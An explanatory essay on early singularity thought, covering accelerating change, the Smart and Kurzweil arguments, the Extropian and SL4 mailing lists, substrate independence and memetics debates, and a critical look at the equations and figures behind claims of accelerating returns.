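# Accelerating change and substrate-independent complexity in early singularity thought

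## Who were the early singularity writers, and what were they trying to explain?

Accelerating change is the claim that the rate of change has been rising, over human history or over the whole history of the universe. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, a small community of futurists used this claim to forecast machines more intelligent than people. John Smart, a systems theorist who ran a website and later a foundation on the subject, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, led the discussion. They expected the acceleration to bring a technological singularity, a point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for earlier models. Members of the community defined "singularity" in different ways.

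Early singularity writers were drawn to a puzzle that comes from two familiar pictures of time. In *The Dragons of Eden*, Sagan (1977) compressed the history of the universe, which he took to be 15 billion years, into one year. On this Cosmic Calendar, humans appear at 10:30 p.m. on 31 December, and recorded history fits into the last ten seconds. In *Cosmic Calendar*, Druyan and Soter later recalculated the dates for a universe of 13.7 billion years, so that one second represents about 430 years. In their version, life begins on 21 September and hard-bodied animals appear on 17 December. Farming begins 23 seconds before midnight, and experimental science begins in the final second.

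Moore's law covers a few decades and a single industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that engineers would keep doubling the number of components on a chip at a steady pace, usually given as every 18 to 24 months.

Smart thought that something connected the evolution of life to the development of computers, though the link was not obvious. In May 2003 he gave a talk to about 30 people in the lounge of a Stanford student residence, which Chou recorded in notes titled *Understanding the Singularity* (2003). Under the heading "Something Curious Is Going On!", Smart presented Sagan's calendar and Moore's law as parts of one curve and called the pattern an unexplained physical phenomenon. That August, the institute he chaired asked in the headline of a press release, Emerson's *Technological Acceleration* (2003), whether acceleration was a hidden law of nature.

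### Substrates and the shapes of growth

A substrate is the physical material in which a process runs. A person can add 2 and 3 on an abacus, in their head or on a pocket calculator and get 5 each time, though the substrate differs. In *What is the Singularity?*, Smart (2001) counted five substrates in a century of computing machinery: mechanical parts, electromechanical parts, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He traced the series back through neurons and genes to atoms, extending his claim about computers to the whole universe.

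A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time, and it stays finite at every date. Emerson (2003), in *The World's First Singularity Conference*, asked what the world would be like if Moore's law held for another 30 years. Doubling every two years would give 15 doublings and a 32,768-fold increase, while doubling every 18 months would give 20 doublings and an increase by a factor of about a million. A small difference in the doubling time therefore makes a very large difference to the outcome.

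In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose a quantity takes eight years to grow from 1 to 2, then four years to reach 4, two years to reach 8 and one year to reach 16. The doubling times 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … add up to 16 years, and the formula for the curve, 16/(16 − t) with t in years, goes to infinity in year 16. If the quantity had kept doubling every eight years, it would have reached only 4 by then. Mathematicians call the point where a formula goes to infinity a singularity. No physical quantity of this kind becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic curve fitted to real data must become inaccurate before it reaches its singularity.

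An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a limit. If a dish holds 10 bacteria and enough food for 1,000, and growth slows as the dish fills, successive generations will number roughly 10, 20, 39, 77, 149, 275, 474, 724, 924 and 994. Someone who saw only the first four counts would report a steady doubling and couldn't tell from those counts that there was a limit.

This is a problem for anyone who forecasts from a rising curve, and Smart knew it. He accepted that populations level off, and he expected chip makers to hit the limits of miniaturisation around 2010. But he argued that such limits apply to one substrate at a time, and that information processing as a whole escapes them by moving to a new one. His evidence was that a new substrate had always turned up. For computers, that record consists of four changes of hardware, which is weak evidence for a general rule. In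 2003 he asked his Stanford audience what they would measure to find out whether global computation was on an S-curve or a J-curve, which keeps bending upwards.

### From Henry Adams to Vernor Vinge

People suspected that history speeds up before the microchip existed. In *A Law of Acceleration*, the American historian Henry Adams (1904) tried to measure this. He estimated that the power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold rise. He made a similar calculation for ocean steamers, starting with the 30,000 horsepower of a ship of 1905 and halving it once a decade to get 234 horsepower for 1835.

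Adams had no statistics for the years before 1820, so he guessed at a slower rate, remarking that the exact period "matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". But the long curve bends because of that slower early rate, which he had assumed. Adams thought that one more generation at the current pace would "require a new social mind". He also allowed that thought might instead reach the limits of its growth, as a plant does.

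The word "singularity" entered this discussion through an obituary, *John von Neumann* by Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about technical progress so fast that it gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam described this in a single sentence, in his own words, and gave no date, so it is hard to say how much von Neumann meant by it.

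I. J. Good, a British mathematician, added a mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again. He called this runaway process an intelligence explosion. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did.

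Good's argument does not depend on Adams's. A feedback loop could start in one laboratory even if history had never accelerated, and a long period of acceleration need not produce a machine that redesigns itself. Much of the later writing on the singularity conflates the two arguments.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, gave singularity writers a way to set dates by asking when computers would match the brain's raw processing power. Smart credited Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) with the first coherent account of what computing and cognitive science meant for the future of mind in the universe. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described a 1992 workshop where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain.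 Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case computers might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, made superhuman intelligence the defining feature of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, there would only be a glut of technical riches. In a paper he presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also held that existing models of the world would stop working at the singularity, but Smart disagreed.

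### The mailing lists

By the time Smart began writing, people who took these arguments seriously had been discussing them online for years. Many belonged to the Extropians, a circle of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to take humans past their biological limits. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* is a searchable archive of about 130,000 messages that some 2,000 people wrote over roughly eight years, on subjects including cryonics, nanotechnology and Mars. Finney, Hanson and colleagues argued with Vinge about the singularity on the list, in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). The novelist Damien Broderick joined in, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written an essay on the subject, "Staring into the Singularity", in 1996.

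Some early singularity writers wanted less debate and more action. In March 1999 they founded *Singularitarians*, a restricted list for people working to reach the singularity as fast as possible. Its charter ruled out general discussion of what the singularity would be like.

SL4 became the better-known offshoot. Its first message dates from 6 February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. The initials stand for Shock Level Four, the far end of a scale Yudkowsky devised. Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* explains that readers place themselves on the scale by asking which future technologies they can face with "calm acceptance". SL4 was a moderated list for people who already knew the basics. It kept its ties to the older group, and the invitation to its first live chat, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, thanks the Extropy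 Institute for the use of its server. One early member recalls in *my recollection of how this all got started*, a memoir written about two decades later, that the main topic was whether artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities, would be safe or dangerous by default.

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky sent his "Plan to Singularity" to three mailing lists, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That July, he and two fellow transhumanists, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He came to pursue Friendly AI, his name for AI designed to have and keep benevolent goals.

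### Smart's foundation and its conferences

Smart approached the subject through cosmic and technological history. He started SingularityWatch.com in 1999, and Edge's *John Smart* describes it as the first website for a fully multidisciplinary study of accelerating change. A newsletter followed in 2001, along with the first of the Future Salons, monthly meetings run by local volunteers. His nonprofit, first called the Institute for Accelerating Change and by 2004 the Acceleration Studies Foundation, then held three conferences at Stanford University.

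The theme of the 2003 conference was acceleration as a process at work throughout the universe. Tyler Emerson, the institute's vice-president, advertised it on the SL4 list. The 24 speakers included Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build general AI. Nanotechnology Now (2003) quoted Smart beforehand as saying that "accelerating change is a fact", but the programme opened with Kurzweil defending his "law of accelerating returns" against the biologist Michael Denton and Ilkka Tuomi, a critic of Moore's law.

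The theme in 2004 was "Physical Space, Virtual Space, and Interface", which covered robots and sensors, online worlds, and the software between people and machines. The organisers counted 42 speakers and 310 participants in the Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Strategic Insights in Accelerating Technological Change* (2004). This was about 40 more participants than the year before, which implies about 270 in 2003, though the blogger had written 300.

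The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Why is Accelerating Change Important?* (2004) offered this more commercial audience examples from transport and manufacturing. In 1869 the railway cut the journey across the United States from six months to six days, and the assembly line later cut the time needed to make a Model T from several days to 90 minutes. Both examples show large gains in speed, but neither shows that such gains were arriving at a rising rate, which is what the foundation's name implies.

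The Accelerating Change conference in September 2005 covered both artificial intelligence and intelligence amplification, the use of technology to strengthen human minds. KurzweilAI's *Accelerating Change 2005 focuses on AI and IA* (2005) announced 51 speakers and emcees, with keynotes by Kurzweil and Vinge. Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing, also spoke, and Peter Norvig, a leading AI researcher, sat on a panel about AI's prospects.

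One debate in the Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) gives a fair idea of how the community reasoned. The organisers noted that the average search query had grown from 1.3 words in 1998 to 2.7 in 2005, called this a doubling in seven years, and asked what it would take to reach 5.4 words in 2012 and 10.8 in 2019. But the two data points fit a straight line as well as they fit a doubling, and a straight line gives 4.1 words in 2012 and 5.5 in 2019.

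The early singularity writers had a small audience. Smart guessed in 2001 that only "a few tens of thousands" of people had come across the idea of the singularity, mostly through the web, but he did not explain how he got the figure. The active core was far smaller. The Acceleration Studies Foundation described itself in *Accelerating Change 2004* (2004) as a community of 3,200, and the SL4 chat room reliably had "a dozen or more people" at any hour.

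The Stanford series ended in 2005. The following year, Emerson and Kurzweil founded the Singularity Summit with the investor Peter Thiel, and the Singularity Institute hosted it, according to *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration* (2008). Smart's foundation later returned to researching acceleration as a universal process. It still believes such a process exists and lists several mechanisms that appear to drive it, but concedes that "science has yet to validate" them.

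## What does it mean to study complexity apart from its substrate?

In his 2001 essay, Smart divided the history of information processing into five epochs: a pre-biological epoch of atoms and molecules, a genetic one of DNA and cells, a neurologic one of neurons, a memetic one of mental patterns, and a technologic one of patterns outside the brain. A meme is a unit of culture, such as a tune or a slogan, that spreads when one mind copies it from another. Smart thought that a given computation took less space, time, energy and matter in each epoch than in the one before. He used "computation" to mean forming an encoded picture of the outside world.

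He called information processing "matter-independent" because he thought it escapes the limits of each material by moving to the next. This goes well beyond substrate independence, the claim that people can describe and explain a process by its organisation, whatever it is made of. For example, addition works the same way on an abacus and a calculator, but this does not show that calculators will keep getting faster.

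In *Evo Devo Universe?*, Smart (2009) again counted five substrates, but he split the pre-biological epoch into physics and chemistry and no longer listed neurons separately. Kurzweil counted six epochs, two of which lie mostly in the future: the merger of human intelligence with technology, and the "waking up" of the universe. People who agree that there is a single sequence can therefore disagree about its stages, which makes claims about what each new stage does harder to test.

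### Three claims in one

Smart's argument combines three claims, which need different kinds of evidence. The first is that one formal account fits processes in different materials. The second is that a single process has passed from material to material. The third is that this process, taken as a whole, is not bound by the limits of any material it passes through.

Natural selection is the best case for describing different substrates in the same terms. It needs variation (individuals differ), heredity (offspring tend to share their parents' differences) and selection (some differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves). Suppose a new version of a bacterial gene, a folk tune or a computer chip design starts with one copy for every thousand of its rival, and leaves 10 per cent more copies than the rival each generation. The ratio of new to old then grows by a factor of 1.1 per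 generation. Since 1.1 to the power of 73 is about 1,050, the new version overtakes the old one in the 73rd generation, whether a generation is a cell division, a singing lesson or a product launch.

The same arithmetic can describe the gene, the tune and the chip without any connection between them. It would also describe living things on a distant planet, even if nothing had ever travelled between that planet and Earth. A shared description therefore doesn't show that the things described belong to one continuous process.

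Kurzweil makes a claim about history when he calls technological evolution "a continuation of biological evolution" in The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs*. The Acceleration Studies Foundation now describes a universal process that began with large-scale cosmic structure and the first supermassive black holes, and has so far reached digital learning systems. The stages are certainly linked by cause, since genes helped build the brains that remember tunes, and people with such brains design chips. But the older processes did not stop when the newer ones began. Bacteria still evolve and people still sing, so the history seems to branch rather than move from one process to the next. A chip design also contains no copy of its designer's genes. Each stage made the next one possible, but it is much less clear that any one thing passed through all of them and sped up on the way.

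Even if continuity is true, escape does not follow. A forest fire can outlast every tree it burns by spreading to the next, but it still needs oxygen and may go out when it reaches a river. Smart's evidence for escape was that information processing had always come to use less space, energy and material, but this does not show that it could use none. Total use can also rise. If a new substrate needs a tenth of the energy for each computation and people then run a hundred times as many computations, they use ten times as much energy as before. Whether physics sets a minimum on the resources each computation needs is a separate question.

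The psychologist Susan Blackmore accepts much of the continuity story but reaches a gloomier conclusion. She treats memes as a new kind of replicator that biological evolution made possible. In a chapter summarised by Dick and Lupisella in *Cosmos and Culture* (2009), she warns that the blind replication of memes could be destructive enough to drive a species extinct.

### Where the common description came from

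In the philosophy of mind, one version of this idea is functionalism, which Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor developed in the 1960s. It holds that a mental state such as pain is defined by its causes and effects, whatever physical material is involved. The view draws on what philosophers call multiple realisability, the observation that different physical systems can be in the same mental state. An octopus has a nervous system very unlike a human one, but if it feels pain, then pain can't be a pattern of activity that only human nerve cells could have. Functionalists were comparing minds, and their argument does not depend on minds forming a historical sequence or improving.

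The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins applied a similar idea to culture. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976) he coined the word "meme", giving tunes as an example. He thought that selection works on replicators, which Evolving Thoughts' *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* explains as information accurately copied into new physical material. The same article objects that Dawkins modelled the replicator on the gene, which is digital, while memes are generally not. Each position in a strand of DNA holds one of four chemical letters, so a letter cannot be slightly off. But people can wear a baseball cap backwards, one of Dawkins's examples, in many slightly different ways. A tune falls between these cases, because a listener who knows the scale will often hear a flat note as the nearest correct one.

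The philosopher Daniel Dennett named the idea "substrate neutrality". In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he argued that natural selection is an algorithm, a formal process that reliably gives a certain kind of result whenever it runs. Johnston (2011), in *Music of Evolution*, lists the three features Dennett had in mind: substrate neutrality (an algorithm's power comes from its logic), underlying mindlessness (each step is simple enough to need no intelligence) and guaranteed results (anyone who carries out the steps correctly will get the result). In a passage quoted in *The Algorithm of Evolution*, Blackmore concluded more generally that Darwin's logic applies to any system with heredity, variation and selection.

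Miłkowski, in *Is Evolution Algorithmic?*, objects that Dennett established this point too easily. If every natural process counts as an algorithm, then evolution is trivially an algorithm, and so is the weather. Miłkowski prefers a stricter definition, under which researchers would have to find out whether evolution is algorithmic. Smart's use of "computation" has the same problem. A desert plant's genes encode the fact of drought in a loose sense, because plants without those genes died, but what an iron atom encodes about its surroundings is much harder to say. If "computation" is broad enough to cover the iron atom, the term adds little to the statement that atoms obey physical laws.

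Christopher Langton, who organised the first workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos in 1987, had a practical reason for separating life from its material. Biologists know only one family of living things, carbon-based and descended from common ancestors, so they struggle to tell what life requires from what merely happened on Earth. He proposed building other examples in computers and elsewhere. Langton's *A New Definition of Artificial Life* reprints his introduction to the workshop's proceedings, in which he expected that people would be able to recognise life "by its dynamic form alone, without reference to its matter".

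About a decade later, Langton was more careful and conceded that a machine might grow, reproduce and respond to its surroundings, as all living things do, without being alive. In his view, living things also direct these functions towards purposes of their own, and nobody yet knew how a physical system comes to do that. He still expected artificial systems to develop such purposes by reproducing and evolving. His concession matters for common description because two systems can match on every function in a list and still differ in something the list leaves out.

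### A gene, a tune and a chip design

The gene fits the Darwinian description best. Mutations occur regardless of what the organism needs, and cells copy DNA so accurately that new mutations change only about one letter in a hundred million from parent to child. If a bacterium divides every 20 minutes, the 73 generations in the earlier example take about a day.

A chip design fits less well. Engineers change a circuit because they expect the change to help, and they reject many bad ideas in simulation before anyone makes a chip, so variation is far from blind. Heredity takes two very different forms. A factory copies one finished design onto millions of chips, but the team working on the next design may borrow from several earlier ones, from textbooks and from competitors. Selection is easier to find, since customers and managers do choose between designs. But if a new generation arrives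 every two years, 73 generations take 146 years, more than twice as long as integrated circuits have existed. Markets can favour a good design by much more than 10 per cent, so this calculation doesn't rule selection out. It does suggest that the gradual selection of small advantages explains little of the progress in chips and that engineers' foresight explains much more, so Dennett's "underlying mindlessness" doesn't describe this process well.

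Chips also do not make chips. Langton distinguished assembly, which is how people make cars, from reproduction, which is how cells make cells. Termites assemble their mounds, but he noted that a colony and its mound together produce more colonies with mounds. By the same reasoning, what reproduces in the technologic epoch is an industry of people, factories and machines. Smart partly agreed, writing in his chapter for Dick and Lupisella that technology was "not yet its own autonomous substrate".

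With the tune, the difficulty is heredity, and here the memeticists, who study culture as a population of memes, met their most persistent critic.

### Do people copy culture or rebuild it?

The French anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in *An Epidemiology of Representations* (2005) that listeners use words as evidence of what a speaker means and build their own thoughts from that evidence, rather than copying the speaker's thoughts as a photocopier would. Imitation works similarly. Someone who watches a cook make a soufflé wants to make a good soufflé, not to reproduce the cook's exact gestures or mistakes. It would be odd to call a difference between the two soufflés a copying error, because the second cook was not trying to copy.

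Sperber and Nicolas Claidière gave an even simpler case in a paper quoted by On Memetics (2014). A lecturer misspells a word on the board, and a student uses her own knowledge of spelling to reconstruct it correctly in her notes. Claidière and Sperber allowed that transmission mixes preservation with reconstruction, and said only evidence can settle which matters more in a given case.

If transmission is so loose, it is puzzling that songs and recipes last for generations. Sperber's answer is that people's changes tend towards what he calls cultural attractors, versions that human minds and circumstances favour, rather than going in random directions. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each singer learns a tune from the previous one and misjudges its speed by a random 5 beats a minute or so. Random errors grow with the square root of the number of steps, so after 100 singers the speed will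 typically be off by about 50 beats a minute. Now suppose that each singer also moves halfway back towards a comfortable 100 beats a minute. The typical departure from 100 then settles at 5/√(1 − 0.5²), or just under 6, however many singers there are, so the tune stays stable even though nobody copies it accurately.

But this kind of stability weakens heredity. If one singer performs the tune 20 beats too fast, the next will tend to be 10 too fast, then 5, 2.5 and 1.25. Suppose people prefer faster versions, so that the singers they learn from are on average 4 beats faster than the rest. With faithful copying, the tune would speed up by 4 beats every generation. With the pull back towards 100, it would settle about 4 beats above 100. Selection can build up large changes only if enough of each small change survives into the next generation. Strong attractors prevent that unless the attractors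 themselves move, and Sperber does say that they have a history.

Sperber (2000) argued in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* that two items can be very similar, and a causal chain can link them, without the second having inherited its form from the first. For example, one person's laugh can set off another's, and the two may sound alike, but the second person didn't learn how to make the sound from the first. In true replication, the information that makes the copy resemble the original has to come from the original.

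*On Memetics* (2013) replies that Sperber misunderstands what memeticists mean by copying, which requires only a causal link and shared information. Two items share information, in the technical sense, if knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. By this standard the second singer does copy the first, since a fast teacher still makes a fast pupil more likely. This definition lets memeticists keep the word "copying", but it also covers weak copying, which can't support the steady build-up of improvements that makes the comparison with genes attractive. *More Memetic Misunderstandings* answers the laughter example by arguing that nobody rejects genetics because genes don't explain hairstyles, so memetics need not explain the sound of a laugh. That is fair, but memeticists still need to say how much of culture is like laughter.

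In *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, Gil-White thinks that critics and memeticists are both wrong to assume that a Darwinian account of culture depends on replication. The tune calculation supports him up to a point, because selection shifted the tempo even though half of every difference disappeared. *Replicate after reading*, another reply to Sperber, accepts much of Sperber's case but holds that the notion of cultural replication is still useful for some explanations.

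The disagreement is narrower than it seems. Scott-Phillips notes that Sperber's school and most other researchers on cultural evolution accept that people reconstruct what they learn. Sperber's school considers this essential to any causal explanation of culture, while most of the others leave it out of their models as a detail. Sperber is still a Darwinian in a broad sense, because he explains large cultural patterns by adding up many small events in a population.

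How a tune lasts is important for Smart's epochs. If it lasts because human brains pull it back toward a certain shape, an account of its "memetic" life has to include facts about those brains. Minds of another kind might pull it toward a different shape. Culture can move between paper, air and silicon quite easily, but what happens to it depends a good deal on the minds it passes through.

### Stars, and a universe with ancestors

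The pre-biological epoch fits the Darwinian description worst. Stars vary in mass and composition. Early stars made heavier elements and scattered them in explosions, and later stars formed from the enriched gas. In his chapter for Dick and Lupisella, Smart calls this a replication cycle. But gas from many stars mixes before new ones form, and a star doesn't inherit its mass from a parent. Astronomers know of no line of stars in which a trait spread because it helped stars produce more stars like themselves. The elements form in much the same way each time because the nuclear physics is the same.

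Smart wrote that galaxies, and the laws of physics themselves, would count as evolving systems only if the universe replicates. To explain how it might, he used the physicist Lee Smolin's theory of cosmological natural selection. Smolin built on an earlier suggestion, described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Earth's Organisms Developed via Evolution*, by the physicists Bryce DeWitt and John Wheeler that the matter crushed inside a black hole might expand into a new universe with different physics. Smolin proposed that the new universe inherits its parent's physics with small changes. Universes whose physics produces more black holes would then have more offspring, so after many generations most universes should be good at making black holes. According to Smart, Smolin's team had used simple mathematical models to test 8 of about 20 fundamental parameters by the mid-1990s, and this universe appeared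 well tuned for producing black holes.

If Smolin is right, Smart has an answer to the objection about stars. A universe would be like an organism, with physical constants as its genes and stars as its organs. Stars would not need to compete to reproduce, just as hearts don't. But this answer changes the theory. Smart says that his five substrates relate to one another in a "mostly noncompetitive, nonevolutionary fashion", and compares their appearance to the growth of an embryo. Selection may operate among universes and among genes on Earth, but the progression from stars to genes to chips now happens through development, and universal Darwinism does not support that claim.

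Biologists can recognise development because they have watched many embryos of the same species pass through the same stages. We can observe only one universe and know of only one planet with life, so nobody can tell whether brains and computers were due to appear or appeared by chance. Smart recognised this uncertainty. He wrote "evo devo" without a hyphen to separate his "speculative philosophy and systems theory" from the established biology of that name. He also wrote that present simulations cannot model a family tree of universes.

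The analogy has another gap, because Smolin's process favours universes that make black holes, and a universe could presumably make many without genes, tunes or chips. To give intelligence a role, Smart drew on the cosmologist Edward Harrison and the complexity theorist James Gardner, who had proposed that intelligent life helps universes to reproduce. Smart expected intelligence's influence to be small in any one cycle, since evolved creatures can change little about how they develop without killing themselves. In Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), he still posed the idea as a question, suggesting that advanced civilisations might meet in black-hole-like domains and then make something more complex, perhaps a new universe. In *Black holes in cosmological natural selection*, Smolin (2014) called a similar proposal elegant but wanted to wait until physicists had tested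 and confirmed the basic theory's few predictions.

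## What was supposed to keep change accelerating?

A run of accelerating changes could be an accident, so Smart and Kurzweil needed to explain why each stage of history would be quicker than the one before. Kurzweil's explanation was feedback, in which people use better tools to make still better ones. Smart thought that complex systems use less space, time, energy and matter for each new step. Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-born cyberneticist, had earlier argued that evolution advances by adding new levels of control on top of old ones.

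### Better tools for making tools

Kurzweil presented his law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and argued for it more fully in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that an evolutionary process uses what one stage produced to create the next, so each stage takes less time. DNA, for example, let evolution keep a record of its experiments. Engineers benefit in the same way. In *Celebrating* (2020), a selection of his essays, Kurzweil recalled that the first computer designers drew their machines on paper, while later ones could use computers to create a very complex system in a couple of days. He also expected people to spend more on a technology as it became more cost-effective, which would increase the growth rate itself.

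Any one method still reaches a limit. Kurzweil called a method a paradigm and expected each paradigm to follow an S-curve, with a new one taking over as the old one levels off. He counted five paradigms in computing, much as Smart did, from the calculators of the 1890 US census and the relay-based machines of wartime codebreakers to integrated circuits. For example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller without losing the vacuum, then switched to transistors.

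To show that growth had continued across all five, Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 machines from across the twentieth century. On a scale where exponential growth makes a straight line, his plot curved upwards. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001.

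A succession of S-curves adds up to steady growth only if each new technology is good enough and arrives on time. Suppose each one can eventually do 100 times as much per dollar as the last, and a new one arrives every 20 years. Performance per dollar then doubles every three years on average, even though each technology levels off. If the next one takes 40 years, the doubling time over that period is six years. Bell Labs made the first transistor in 1947, about ten years before computer makers switched to transistors, so that replacement was ready in time, but Kurzweil's law doesn't explain why one should be ready every time.

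### What the equations assume

Kurzweil put the feedback argument into equations, most clearly in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his next book on the subject. Let V be computing power per unit cost, and let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, so V = aW, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power, so dW/dt = bV. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W₀e^(abt), where W₀ is the initial knowledge. If ab is 0.1 per year, knowledge doubles every 6.9 years.

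To get the upward curve in his chart, Kurzweil assumed that spending on computation, N, also grows exponentially, as N = ce^(gt). Knowledge then grows at the rate dW/dt = bNV = abce^(gt)W, which gives W = W₀ exp[(abc/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]. This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. If knowledge starts out growing at 10 per cent a year and spending doubles every decade, the doubling time for knowledge is 6.9 years at the initial growth rate, 3.5 years at the rate reached after ten years, and 1.7 years at the rate reached after twenty. The final formula in the 2001 essay contains a slip that makes it the exponential of t², whose growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage.

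All the extra acceleration comes from the growth of N, which is an assumption built into the equations. If spending levels off, the growth rate stops rising and W returns to ordinary exponential growth. Spending on computers can grow faster than the economy for a long time, but not forever.

Moravec (1999) had earlier got a more dramatic result from similar equations in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. The paper assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, as when one invention halves the work a task needs and another doubles the number of circuits in a given space, so computing power V is the exponential of knowledge W. If people add to knowledge at a steady rate, W = t and V = e^t, which is Moore's law. If computers do all the research, knowledge grows at the rate V and V = −1/t, where t is negative before the singularity and V becomes infinite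 at t = 0.

Moravec's first case is a problem for Kurzweil because it produces Moore's law without any feedback from computers to research. If the number of human researchers grows exponentially, Moravec's assumption also gives a double exponential, and so an upward curve like Kurzweil's, without that feedback. Kurzweil's chart is therefore consistent with his mechanism but is not much evidence for it.

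Moravec soon decided that he had been too optimistic. New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through more knowledge takes more computation. He weakened the link between knowledge (W) and computing power (V) step by step, and was surprised that his equations still produced a singularity until V was proportional to W. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 2003) examined more carefully where the singularity disappears. In the table, W starts at 1 in every row.

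| Growth rate of W | Solution | W at t = 0.9 | When W becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | e^t | 2.5 | Never |
| W^1.1 | (10/(10 − t))^10 | 2.6 | t = 10 |
| W² | 1/(1 − t) | 10 | t = 1 |
| W(1 + ln W) | exp(e^t − 1) | 4.3 | Never |
| W(1 + ln W)² | exp(t/(1 − t)) | 8,103 | t = 1 |

Any exponent even slightly above 1 gives a singularity at a finite date. But the first two rows differ by only 4 per cent at t = 0.9, so someone living early on the curve would have little evidence to distinguish them. By t = 5 they have reached 148 and 1,024, so the difference could be detected with a long run of good data.

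Kurzweil rejected the W² case because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because he thought the data fitted a double exponential. He chose the fourth row instead and justified its logarithm as a network effect, in which each user's benefit from a network grows in proportion to the logarithm of the network's size. His objection also applies to this choice, because finite matter and energy rule out an endless double exponential.

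A contributor to *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity* pointed out that "a simple resistive term" is enough to remove any singularity, and that real systems always have such a term. For instance, if W grows at the rate W² minus a drag of 0.001W³, it levels off at 1,000. While W is small, growth looks almost the same with or without the drag.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known figure is his prediction of roughly 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumed that the rate doubles every decade. Counting each decade at its final rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years, while counting each at its starting rate gives 10,230. If the rate rises smoothly, as it presumably would, the total is about 14,800.

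Kurzweil seems to have counted each decade's progress at the rate reached by the end of that decade. The Long Now Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil*, a summary of one of his talks, gives 10,000 years of change in the next 90 years and 20,000 in the next 100, and this method gives 10,220 and 20,460. It also explains his claim, repeated in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), that a century of progress would take only 25 years, since two and a half decades give 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 years of progress. With a smoothly rising rate, a century of progress would take 30 years.

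These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the doubling time. If the rate doubled every 20 years, the century would bring roughly 900 years of progress. Kurzweil's evidence for a ten-year doubling time came partly from charts of historical milestones and partly from how quickly people take up inventions. In a panel talk printed in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he noted that electricity and the telephone took decades to reach a quarter of the US population, while the World Wide Web took only a few years. But telephone companies had to run a wire to every house, and the early Web used those existing wires, so its fast adoption doesn't show that people were inventing equally important things more often.

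Kurzweil also wrote that the world would make 20 years of progress in the 14 years to 2014, and the same again in the next seven. In *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his books, Bess kept halving these intervals. Continued forever, they add up to 28 years, and the fifteenth packs the achievements of the whole twentieth century into about eight hours. Bess took this for exponential growth and called it absurd, but it is the hyperbolic growth that Kurzweil had rejected. Kurzweil's rounded figures made this an easy mistake. If the rate of progress doubles each decade, the first four 20-year blocks of progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the fifteenth takes 11 months. Bess's comparison to a nuclear chain reaction is sounder, since a chain reaction doubles very quickly until it uses up its fuel or blows it apart.

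### STEM compression

Smart calls this shrinking use of space, time, energy and matter STEM compression. 33rd Square's *John Smart Talks Digital Twins, AI and STEM Compression* (2013) explains that he applies the term to the most complex systems of each period, from galaxies to living things to technology. He first called it MEST compression and later rearranged the initials.

Computers are the simplest example of the argument. Light takes a billionth of a second to travel 30 centimetres, so if engineers shrink a machine from 30 centimetres across to 3, its parts can exchange ten times as many signals per second. Smaller machines also need less material, so people can build more of them for the same cost. With more and faster machines, engineers should find the next way to shrink things sooner. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *What is Accelerating Change?* (2004) concluded that systems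 of this kind "avoid normal limits to exponential growth".

The Acceleration Studies Foundation describes STEM compression, Smart's term, as growth in both the density and the efficiency with which systems use resources, but density can increase without efficiency. If engineers fit the same circuits into half the space and the power stays the same, the chip is denser but no more efficient, and each cubic millimetre produces twice as much heat. Heat can therefore limit further increases in density.

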